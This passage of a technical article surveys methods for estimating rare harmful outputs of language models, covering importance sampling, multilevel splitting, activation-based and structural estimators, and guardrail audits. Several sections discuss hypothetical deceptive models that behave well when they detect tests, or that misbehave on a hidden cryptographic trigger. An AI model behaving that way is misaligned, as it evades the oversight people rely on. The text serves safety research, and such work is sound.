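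Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the same model, modified to give harmful answers more often. A stronger modification produces more harmful answers, but also more answers that the original model would almost never write, which makes the importance weights uneven. They therefore blend the modified model with the original and search automatically for the settings that give the most stable estimates.

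Importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 10^-4. In tests on ordinary questions that invited flattery or made-up facts, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours.

These checks stop at 10^-4, because one harmful answer in 10,000 is the smallest nonzero rate the reference samples can give. They are also unreliable near that limit, because Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers in the reference samples. A request with a true rate of 10^-5 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is included, its reference rate will be at least ten times too high.

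Some of their estimates are far lower. For one request to Phi-4, they report a harmful-answer rate of 5 × 10^-12. Plain sampling would need about 200 billion answers to expect one harmful one, so nobody has checked this figure. The true rate may be that low, but the estimate could also be this low because the proposal missed the most likely way for the model to reach a harmful answer.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers in parallel with the original model, without building a modified one. They pause at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in the behaviour. They then copy answers from small groups and drop some from large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same.

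Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and 990 look harmless while 10 look suspicious. The method might continue with 500 of each. Every harmless-looking answer would then have a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198, and every suspicious one 0.01/500 = 0.00002. The final estimate is unbiased however the method groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it less accurate.

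The main test used a small story-writing model and counted stories that a classifier scored as toxic. For one prompt, about a million plain samples produced 13 toxic stories, which gave a reference rate of 1.24 × 10^-5. The best grouping was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling, while grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

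Over 40 runs, the estimates from the best grouping averaged 1.29 × 10^-5, close to the reference. But their standard deviation was 2.00 × 10^-5, so a single run could easily be far off. The reference also has a relative error of about 28%, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

Liu and colleagues also broadened the definition of the event after sampling, by lowering the toxicity cut-off for another prompt. This raised the reference rate from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. Two methods with proposals built for the original definition, including Angell and colleagues' method, then gave estimates about 60% too low, while the weighted ensembles were off by 1% to 14%. The low estimates are an experimental example of the problem of missed routes, because a proposal built for the most toxic stories produces too few of the milder ones.

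### Checks down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues made much stricter tests possible by choosing events whose true rates they could calculate accurately. In the main tests, the event was that a chosen token appeared in a text of up to 50 tokens. At each position, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Adding up the chosen token's probabilities at every position, up to and including the one where it first appears, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's rate. Texts that never contain the token also contribute to this estimate. For the rarest events, near 10^-9, the calculated rates had relative errors of only about 1%.

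The method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model as the proposal. Training rewards the copy for moving towards the event and penalises it for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The method adjusts the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. The reward comes from a substitute signal, such as the probability of the chosen token at each position, so training doesn't need any examples of the event.

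Yang and colleagues judged each method by how many samples it needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. They avoided average squared error because rare, enormous overestimates can dominate it, and a bad proposal looks good if none of those overestimates occur during testing.

For 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small and events with rates between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Training the proposal took another 38,400 texts. With all computation included, the method was still about 950 times as efficient as plain sampling.

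The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three chosen words had to appear in any order, the method was at most 11 times as efficient as plain sampling, including training. Some of those events were more common, which reduces the possible gain. For an event with a rate of about 0.3%, plain sampling was about 59 times as efficient as the method, including training.

These tests provided a good substitute signal, but there may not be one for harmful actions. Yang and colleagues suggest that if the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, training could reward the delete command. This works if every route to the event involves that command. If an agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, the proposal might never learn to overwrite, and the penalty for moving away from the original model wouldn't restore that route.

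The table compares how far down researchers have checked these estimates.

| Source | Event | Lowest rate checked |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | A chosen token is the model's top choice | About 10^-9 |
| Yang and colleagues | A chosen token appears in a text | About 10^-9 |
| Liu and colleagues, main test | A classifier scores a story as toxic | 1.2 × 10^-5 |
| Angell and colleagues | A judge scores an answer as harmful | 10^-4 |

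All the checks at probabilities near 10^-9 concern individual tokens. For harmful or toxic text, the lowest rates in the table are at least a thousand times higher than a guardrail threshold of 10^-8. Yang and colleagues consider it a research topic in itself to find events that are realistic, very rare and verifiable.

### Models that can only be queried

Calculating the weights for importance sampling requires token probabilities, and some methods also modify the model. Outside researchers often can't get token probabilities from commercial models or modify them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies multilevel splitting to the prompts, which requires seeing only the responses.

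A separate open model turns lists of random numbers into prompts. The method measures the responses, keeps the lists that gave the most extreme results, and makes small random changes to them to produce the next set. If two rounds each keep 10% of the lists, and 30 of 100 responses then pass the final limit, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003.

Eshra and colleagues applied the method to excessively long responses from ten open models and from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to repetitive responses from the open models only. Some estimates took as few as 200 queries. These behaviours waste computing power but are otherwise mostly harmless. It is also easy to score how close a response comes to them, since a response of 2,000 tokens is clearly closer to the length limit than one of 200. There may be no way to tell from a refusal how close a model came to a harmful answer.

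The rates also depend on the artificial distribution of prompts, so using a different open model to generate the prompts can change the rates. Eshra and colleagues say their figures allow controlled comparisons between models but are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### From test queries to deployment

Slightly rewording a request can greatly change the rate of harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. One rewording of the Phi-4 request raised its estimated rate from 5 × 10^-12 to 0.0015, a factor of 300 million. A developer therefore has to estimate the risk across all the requests users might send, including some much riskier than any in the test.

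If a fraction F of requests have a harmful-answer rate no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is

1 − F^n.

For example, suppose one request in a thousand has a rate above 10%. Among 1,000 new requests, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a rate that high, and among 10,000 it is almost certain.

The simplest way to estimate F is to count test requests, but this fails for rates above the highest one in the test. If none of 2,000 test requests has a rate above 50%, the formula predicts that no future request will, however many users send. Yet by the 3/n rule, the test is consistent with up to 0.15% of requests having rates above 50%, and at that share 10,000 new requests would almost certainly include at least one.

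Researchers can extrapolate using *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must belong to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) fits one of these families to the riskiest test requests and extends it to a larger number of requests.

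Suppose that in a test of 10,000 requests, 100 have rates above 10^-5, ten have rates above 10^-4 and one has a rate above 10^-3. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million requests should have a rate of about 0.1. But this forecast is sensitive to the slope of the trend. With only ten requests in the fitted tail, the slope has a standard error of about 32%, so the forecast ranges from about 0.02 to 0.4. Extrapolating to ten million requests would give a rate of 1, the maximum possible, so the trend cannot continue indefinitely.

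The forecast also depends on the rates that go into it. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that sampling enough answers to measure each request's rate of harm took too much computation. They instead calculated the probability that the model would write one harmful answer they had composed. That probability is easy to calculate exactly, but it leaves out every other harmful answer the model could give. Two requests with the same probability of producing that answer could have very different total rates of harm.

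Angell and colleagues instead used their importance-sampling estimates of the total rate. They randomly split the 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% to forecast the highest rates among the other 70%. They counted test requests directly, without fitting one of the three families, and the forecasts were close.

This was a fairly easy test. The second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, whereas a company might test thousands of requests and then receive billions. The random split also put rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the forecasts were rarely tested on an entirely new subject. The rates in both groups came from the same estimation method, so any route that its proposal distribution missed would have lowered both the forecast and the result used to check it.

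All these forecasts assume that future requests come independently from the same distribution as the test requests. A new group of users, a new use for the model or a widely copied prompt would break that assumption. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until the model complies would also break it.

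## Can a network's internal activations reveal a risk that no test has triggered?

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting return an estimate of zero unless they produce the dangerous behaviour at least once. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose researchers include Wu and Hilton, wants to estimate the probability without finding an example, by using the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between its input and its output.

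### Why an example may be impossible to find

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) imagines an AI engineering assistant and a detector that flags catastrophic suggestions. Suppose the detector flags a suggestion only if 20 internal features are extreme at once, and each is extreme for one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability is

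(1/100)^20 = 10^-40.

Nobody could find an input that activates all the features needed for a catastrophe by random search, but about 10,000 ordinary inputs would be enough to measure how often each feature activates to within 10%. Multiplying these frequencies gives an estimate of how often the features activate together. As with aircraft failures, a shared cause could invalidate this estimate.

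Wu and Hilton give an example using SHA-256, a standard program that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits, called a hash. Suppose a model outputs the hash of its input, and the rare event is one particular hash. Finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling estimates the probability as zero. But treating each bit as a fair coin flip gives an estimate of 2^-256, or about 10^-77.

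The coin-flip estimate depends on an assumption about how the program works. If someone had added a line that outputs the chosen hash whenever the input contains a certain password, the estimate could be far too low, so a method based on the program's structure has to detect that line.

The Alignment Research Center is particularly concerned about a deceptive model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. If such a model mistook a test for real use once in a trillion inputs, a team that tried a billion inputs would have a 0.1% chance of seeing the mistake. A structural estimate of the probability of catastrophe might still be much higher for this model than for a harmless one, even if the estimate were inaccurate.

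### Fitting a bell curve

The simplest form of *activation extrapolation* uses the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens. For each prompt, a developer records how far the target token's score is below the highest score of any other token. The developer then fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to these gaps and uses it to estimate the probability that the gap shrinks to zero.

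If the gap averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, it closes only when it falls five standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10^-7 under a normal distribution. With the same mean and standard deviation, a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, gives 6.6 × 10^-4, about 2,300 times as much.

With 65,536 prompts, the developer would notice this mistake because the gap would close about 43 times. For much rarer events, the prompts contain no examples, so the developer has to assume a shape for the tail. A slightly modified version of this method barely beat a constant guess in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

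### Quadratic logit decomposition

Their main activation method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, makes more use of each prompt. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on n prompts and record the activations just before the model converts them into token scores. In the benchmark's models, each record is a list of 512 numbers.
2. *Whiten* the records, which means shifting, rescaling and mixing the numbers so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated.
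3. Choose a direction, and split each record into its component along that direction and everything else. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest whitened record that would make the model output the target token.
4. Combine the first part of every record with the second part of every record. This gives n² synthetic records, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

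With 65,536 prompts, there are about 4.3 billion synthetic records. The algorithm doesn't have to check each one, because for any given second part, the first parts that produce the target form a single interval. It can also reuse the same prompts for every target token, while the importance samplers need new model runs for each token.

Suppose each part is a single number and eight prompts give the pairs (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2), and (0, 0) four times. Both parts have mean zero and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. The model outputs the target token if the two parts add up to at least 4. None of the eight prompts does this, so plain sampling estimates the probability as zero. The decomposition pairs every first part with every second part, which gives 64 combinations. Only one of them, 2 + 2, reaches 4, so it estimates the probability as 1/64, or about 0.016.

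The method helps most when the target depends equally on both parts. Under Wu and Hilton's formula for two independent parts that follow bell curves, detecting an event with a probability of 10^-8 takes roughly 10,000 prompts if the parts matter equally, and 28,000 if one matters twice as much. If only one part matters, it takes 100 million, the same as plain sampling.

### Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent

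Recombining the parts is valid only if they are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. In the eight pairs above, whenever one part is 2 or −2, the other is 0. If this is true of all prompts, the parts never reach 2 together and the true probability is zero.

The table compares three possibilities. In all three, each part is 2 with probability 1/8, −2 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise, and the two parts are uncorrelated.

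| Relationship between the parts | True probability that both are 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Never extreme together | 0 | 1/64 |
| Independent | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Always extreme together, with the same sign half the time | 1/16 | 1/64 |

The possible error grows as the extreme values become rarer. If each had a probability of one in 10,000, the estimate would be 10^-8 in all three cases. But the true probability in the last case would be 5 × 10^-5, which is 5,000 times the estimate.

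When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more than 65,536 prompts, its accuracy improved, then levelled off, and remained worse than that of the importance samplers. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, since extra prompts should have removed the other main source of error.

### Splitting in activation space

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu apply multilevel splitting to activations, which, unlike text, an algorithm can change by tiny amounts.

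The score is the target token's lead over the best other token, and is negative when the target is behind. The algorithm starts with 2,000 whitened records from real prompts and keeps the 40% with the highest scores. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, then varies each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the cutoff for that 40%. It repeats this until the target token is in the lead. An event with a probability of 10^-8 takes about 20 rounds, because 0.4^20 is about 1.1 × 10^-8.

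An assumed distribution of activations, or *prior*, keeps the random steps from drifting to values that the network would almost never produce. Parulekar and Liu use a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom for each whitened number. They tested this choice on 12 target tokens with prompts made of hexadecimal characters. With a bell curve as the prior, the estimates for 11 of the 12 tokens were at least a thousand times too low. With a t distribution, this happened for six tokens at ten degrees of freedom, one at five, and none at three. The choice of prior mattered much less for two other types of prompt.

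The prior also treats the whitened numbers as independent, so the method shares the decomposition's main weakness. The one remaining failure disappeared with a prior that let all the numbers be extreme together. The algorithm may also find activations that no actual prompt can produce.

Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers' estimates often collapsed to zero. The decomposition avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens. Splitting was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token. Their standard deviation was 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude across the settings examined, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for the decomposition.

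Repeated runs on the same token gave very similar answers. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors, so a developer can't check an estimate by repeating it. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per token as the decomposition.

### When the ranking depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu's replacement for the benchmark's Itakura–Saito loss is the *shifted-power loss*. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

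∫ from p to q of (t − p) / (t + τ)^λ dt.

The small constant τ keeps the loss finite at zero, and λ controls how much more heavily the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. In the average over tokens, each loss is multiplied by p^(λ − 2) so that a tenfold error counts about the same at 10^-9 as at 10^-5. When τ is zero and λ is 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. The table gives the weighted loss for tenfold errors when τ is zero.

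| λ | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

Changing λ can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high, while the other's are exactly right for half the tokens and ten times too low for the rest. With λ at 1.5, their average losses are 2.96 and 1.48, so the second method ranks higher. With λ at 2, the losses are 1.40 and 3.35, so the first does.

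The same reversal happened on the benchmark. These are the average losses for the four-layer model:

| Method | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting in activation space | 28 | 4,547 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 47 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 707 | 538,000 |

Splitting did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The decomposition did best when underestimates counted more, because its errors are usually overestimates. The ranking also reversed on the one-layer model, but on the two-layer model the two methods nearly tied at λ = 1.5.

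The importance samplers came first in Wu and Hilton's results but last here, mainly because Parulekar and Liu didn't apply the correction based on known true rates, so estimates of zero received the full penalty. They also fixed an error in the public code for the decomposition, which improved its results. Splitting's lead at λ = 1.5 is less certain than it appears in the table, because splitting no longer beat the decomposition on every model when Parulekar and Liu excluded the tokens with the least reliable reference rates.

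Parulekar and Liu suggest a λ of 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. But a high λ penalizes underestimates so heavily that a useless method can look good. With λ at 3, a method that gives every rare event a probability of 1 has a loss of about 0.5, while a method that is exactly right 98% of the time and ten times too low otherwise has a loss of 0.81. A developer who chose the method with the lower loss would pick the first, and a guardrail that used it would block everything.

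### Following a distribution through the network

The Alignment Research Center's longer-term aim is to calculate probabilities from a network's weights, without running any inputs through it. One approach starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates the mean and covariance of the first layer's activations. It then approximates those activations with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, and repeats this for each later layer. The distribution at the last layer gives an estimate of the event's probability.

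Replacing a distribution with a bell curve even once can badly distort its tail. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If its input follows a standard bell curve, its output exceeds 5 with probability 2.9 × 10^-7. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as that output (0.40 and 0.58) exceeds 5 with probability 1.6 × 10^-15, which is about 180 million times smaller. The next layer adds up many such outputs, which usually brings the total closer to a bell curve, but the estimated tail can still be inaccurate.

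The Alignment Research Center considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for two other reasons. One is that it discards information about how the network computed each number. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the answers match. They always do, but the method treats them as two independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that they match. Similarly, if a catastrophe depends on a single one-in-a-million condition that the network checks twice, the method could estimate its probability as 10^-12.

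The other flaw appears when an event may be impossible. Suppose a function is equally likely to trigger on none of its N possible inputs or on exactly one, and we can't feasibly find out which. A reasonable estimate of the chance that a random input triggers it is 1/(2N). A method that considers only activations that real inputs produce can give a positive estimate only when the triggering input exists, so it can't reliably give 1/(2N). A method that also allows impossible combinations of activations can be badly wrong on a network that checks its own activations for consistency. The Center therefore suggested tracking summary statistics instead of a complete distribution.

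### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more specific goal, the *matching sampling principle*. The principle is the conjecture that every network has a short explanation of its structure that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling, in about the same time. The explanation could be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

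The algorithm must reason from structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate an average output of 1. If a structural method had only a rough argument that the average should be zero, it would estimate 100/2^n, because nothing in its explanation connects the tested inputs to the others. If the network always outputs 1, the explanation has to include the reason.

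*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieves this for one class of networks, multilayer perceptrons with random weights and bell-curve inputs. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The algorithm takes the weights of a particular network and tracks *cumulants* from layer to layer. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a bell curve, such as skew.

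For a sufficiently wide network of fixed depth, the fastest version provably needs less computation than sampling, by a factor roughly proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes a sufficiently small target error and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers, the algorithms beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the events became rarer.

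Accuracy is worse in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the average squared error is at most proportional to

(depth / width)^K,

where K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. With K at 3 and a width of 256, going from four layers to 32 raises this limit 512-fold. Tracking another order reduces the error but multiplies the cost by roughly the width.

### A contest that sampling won, and one it was losing

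In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a public competition to improve on these algorithms. Sampling methods won the first phase, which used random networks of width 256 and depth 32. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, measured the Center's second-order method, which tracks only means and covariances. The method's average squared error was about 39 times that of Henry's own sampling entry, according to the July version of the write-up, which Henry amended with an erratum in August.

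Henry's experiments suggest that errors build up from layer to layer. When each layer started from the correct means and covariances, the last layer's error was lower than the sampling entry's. When the method used its own results from the previous layer, the error was 52 times higher. Correcting only the covariances made the final estimate worse, because their errors had partly cancelled the errors in the means.

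Other entries are consistent with this. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran a fixed, carefully chosen set of inputs through every network and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's ordinary sampling reference. Team Puffi's structural entry, in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, scored about ten times worse than skye_nygaard's.

Structural methods did far better in the second phase, which used wider, shallower networks (width 1,024, depth 16). In September 2026, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that these methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200. 504aldo's entry tracked skew and part of the fourth cumulant, and its squared error was about 185 times lower than the Center's covariance method. Ignoring skew in only the last layer made the error ten times higher.

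| Test | Width | Depth | Depth / width | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | Structural methods |
| Contest, first phase | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Sampling |
| Contest, second phase | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Structural methods |

The pattern fits the conjecture that accuracy depends on the ratio of depth to width. But all these networks had random weights, and the contest scored estimates of average outputs, which are much easier to sample than rare events. Henry argues that structural methods are most useful where sampling is unreliable, as it is for rare events, so the first phase doesn't show how useful they are for estimating catastrophic risk.

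### From random networks to trained ones

Training creates structure that random weights lack. The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect its cumulant method to work even on a network with one hidden layer if the output weights are trained. The method drops high-order cumulants on the assumption that they are small, but in a trained network they may be the largest. In 2025 the Center reported substantial progress on a different method for this case, but not a complete solution. Parulekar and Liu's methods do work on trained language models, but have been tested only on models with one to four layers.

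Another general objection, from complexity theory, is that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. The Alignment Research Center accepts this but argues that detecting a model that deliberately causes harm requires less than solving this general problem.

Its example is a model that acts catastrophically when its input satisfies a logical formula made of many clauses. A random input satisfies a typical three-variable clause with probability 7/8, so for 100 clauses with no variables in common the probability is (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 × 10^-6. If the clauses share variables, the true probability may be very different and may be infeasible to calculate. But if someone chose the formula at random, 1.6 × 10^-6 is still the right average over the formulas they might have chosen.

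If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, the estimate could be far too low. The Center replies that the training process must then contain information about that selection, and that a parallel process could use this information to correct the estimate. The Center expects the parallel process to need about as much compute as training. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a realistic model.

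Even a method that learns from a trained network may learn the wrong features. A feature that represents whether a plan is lethal could be crucial for predicting catastrophe but almost useless for describing ordinary activations. A model of the activations trained to minimise its average error may therefore leave it out. The Center lists finding a better training objective as a major open question.

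Finally, the estimate depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose a deceptive model misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which it predicts someone will publish. If the solution is 256 bits long, a random input of that length has about a 10^-77 chance of matching it, so even a perfect estimate of the risk on random inputs would be that small. But once someone publishes the solution, users may enter it every day. The Center acknowledges that its methods would miss this danger unless the input distribution reflected everything the model had learned about its future inputs. Constructing such a distribution remains an unsolved problem.

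## Would these estimation methods make a guardrail more trustworthy?

Even with these limits, sampling and activation methods could help a guardrail. Developers could use them to audit how often the guardrail lets dangerous actions through, and to train a system to lower its estimated failure rate. The guardrail could also use them to average the probability of harm over theories more accurately. But these methods don't correct a model that is wrong about the world.

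### Auditing the guardrail

An audit estimates the guardrail's *miss rate*, the share of proposed actions that the guardrail allows but a stronger check finds too dangerous. The check can be slow and expensive because it examines only the actions in the audit. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker but trusted AI system to check a stronger one. The weaker system would get more time, could question the stronger one about each part of its plan, and would flag anything it didn't understand. At the chemical plant, the check might be a team of engineers with a simulator. They should judge whether an action's risk exceeds C instead of relying on a single trial, because an action with a 10% chance of causing an accident will usually end safely.

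An estimation algorithm also needs a precise definition of a miss. Wu and Hilton suggest counting a model's code as buggy if GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, gives a reply ending in "yes". Similarly, a miss could be a case where the guardrail's estimate is at or below C but a checking model answers "yes" when asked whether the risk is above C.

Developers must then specify how the actions arise, for example by giving the agent tasks from a fixed collection in a simulated environment. Importance sampling requires the probability of everything the agent writes. If the proposal changes only the agent, the simulator's probabilities are not needed, because they are the same in both distributions and cancel out of the weights.

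The miss rate is how often the agent proposes dangerous actions multiplied by how often the guardrail allows them. If one proposal in ten million is dangerous and the guardrail allows 10% of those, the miss rate is 10^-8. If the agent were replaced by one that makes a dangerous proposal once in a thousand, the same guardrail would have a miss rate of 10^-4. An audit should therefore report both factors. The rate at which the guardrail allows dangerous actions is much easier to measure, since 400 dangerous actions are enough to estimate a 10% rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, provided they are a representative sample.

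A weak check makes the miss rate look too low. If it detects only 1% of the dangerous actions that the guardrail allows, a miss rate of 10^-8 appears as 10^-10. The Alignment Research Center argues that such a check could still distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one, because the deceptive model would trigger it more often. But the audit gives no information about any kind of dangerous action that the check can never detect.

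The result applies to other actions only as far as the audit's distribution covers them. If no action is more than K times as common in deployment as in the audit, the miss rate in deployment is at most K times the audited rate. For example, if the audited rate is 10^-8 and K is 100, the miss rate in deployment is at most 10^-6. The audited rate doesn't limit the miss rate for actions that the audit could never produce.

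Developers can widen the distribution by adding random variation or by including the output of a red team, a group that deliberately looks for failures. If 1% of the audited actions come from the red team's procedure, the miss rate on those actions is at most 100 times the overall rate. This holds even if the red team never finds a failure, provided the estimate of the overall rate is correct.

An audit measures the combined effect of the errors in the guardrail's estimates, but doesn't reduce any of them. Because it measures this effect against the stronger check, it can't reveal mistakes that the check shares.

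### Sampling theories by weight times harm

Suppose a theory has a weight of 0.001 and predicts certain harm, while all the other theories predict almost none. The probability of harm is then about 0.001. But if the guardrail samples 100 theories by weight, the chance that it misses the dangerous one is

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90.

About 90% of the time, the estimate is therefore close to zero.

The guardrail could instead sample each theory in proportion to its weight times the harm it predicts. It would then nearly always draw the dangerous theory, and importance weights would correct for the oversampling. Each sample's score would be

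weight × harm / sampling probability,

which is exactly the probability of harm whichever theory the guardrail draws, so a single sample would be enough. The difficulty is that the sampling probabilities have to add up to 1, so the guardrail must divide each product by the sum of all the products. That sum is the probability of harm it is trying to calculate.

Rainforth, Golinski and colleagues (2020), in *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference*, propose a general method for averages of this kind. For a guardrail, it means writing the probability of harm as a ratio,

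sum of (prior × likelihood × harm) / sum of (prior × likelihood),

and estimating the two sums separately, with a sampler suited to each. *Expectation Programming* (2021) explains the advantage. With ideal samplers, the error can be as small as desired for a fixed number of samples, whereas methods that use one set of samples for both sums have a minimum error. In this example, ordinary sampling has a relative error of about 316% with 100 theories. The best possible single set of importance samples would reduce it to about 20%.

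A guardrail won't have ideal samplers, but it can approach the dangerous theories gradually. Llorente, Martino and Delgado (2025), in *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration*, use a series of distributions proportional to weight × harm^t, with t rising from 0 to 1. If the other theories in the example each give a harm probability of 10^-9, the share of samples that come from the dangerous theory changes as follows:

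| t | Share from the dangerous theory |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1/3 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 99.9999% |

The logarithm of the probability of harm is the integral, from t = 0 to t = 1, of the average of ln(harm) at each t. Here that average is about −20.7 for the first third of the range and close to zero afterwards, so the integral is about −6.9 and the probability of harm is about 0.001. Theories that predict exactly zero harm need separate treatment because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

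In some cases, the Scientist AI could use a simpler remedy, which is to calculate the average probability of harm directly instead of sampling. In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues describe an "Explainer" that proposes statements relevant to a question and a predictor that then samples whether each is true. Suppose the Explainer proposes "this setting disables the safety valve", and the predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.001. In 100 samples, the predictor will usually draw "false" every time. The guardrail could instead compute the probability of harm if the statement is true and if it is false, then weight each result by the probability of that case, which would give the right average. This takes two evaluations for one statement and 1,024 for ten, because each combination of true and false needs its own evaluation. It also works only if the Explainer proposes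 the important statement.

All these methods bring the guardrail's estimate closer to Q, the predictor's own probability of harm, but they don't bring Q closer to the exact posterior or to the real-world probability.

### Can a trained sampler find the dangerous theories?

The theories that predict the most harm differ from one action to the next, so the guardrail would have to repeat this search for each one. Developers could instead train a GFlowNet that takes the action as input and samples theories in proportion to prior × likelihood × harm. But it might never learn to produce some of the theories that matter.

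*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) illustrates this with a chain of states that has a high reward at the far end. At each state, the sampler either stops or moves on. If it moves on half the time, it gets through 30 states about once in a billion attempts, so a network that learns only from its own samples will almost never reach the reward. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) explains that a region the network rarely visits has little influence on training, so the network continues to rarely visit it. According to *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026), the training loss can appear to have converged while the network's probabilities are badly wrong in regions it hasn't discovered.

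Training several networks doesn't necessarily help. *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) reports an experiment in which the target was a set of rings on a 31-by-31 grid. Three networks trained independently concentrated on the same easily reached inner ring, and together they gave a distant ring a probability of less than 1.1 × 10^-10. Three networks trained to cooperate gave it 0.77 and matched the target much better. Results were similar for all three random seeds. Developers who took the independent networks' agreement as evidence of good coverage would have underestimated the distant ring's probability by a factor of billions.

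The distant ring was hard to reach even though it wasn't improbable under the target distribution. The same may be true of a dangerous theory, because multiplying by harm can give the theory most of the target's probability without making it any easier for the network to find.

Several methods besides cooperation offer a partial remedy. *Boosted GFlowNets* trains networks one after another, each directed towards regions that the earlier ones neglected, and proves that under mild assumptions the additions don't reduce existing coverage. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) describes several ways of using Monte Carlo searches to supply training examples that the network wouldn't have generated itself. But no one can list all the theories about a chemical plant to check which ones a sampler has missed, whereas researchers could measure coverage exactly on the grid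 because it has only 961 cells.

Missed theories are an even greater problem for the cautious harm bounds, which use the most alarming plausible theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for it by sampling at a low *temperature*, which means raising each theory's score to a high power so that the highest scores dominate. If two theories have scores of 0.1 and 0.005, sampling in proportion to the scores picks the first 95% of the time, and squaring the scores raises this to 99.75%. For the bound with a plausibility cut-off, the score could be the theory's harm probability if it passes the cut-off, and zero otherwise.

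An incomplete search can only make that bound too low, because the most alarming theory it finds can't be more alarming than the worst one that exists. Importance sampling of the average at least sometimes overestimates, and over many repetitions these overestimates balance the underestimates.

### Training against the estimate

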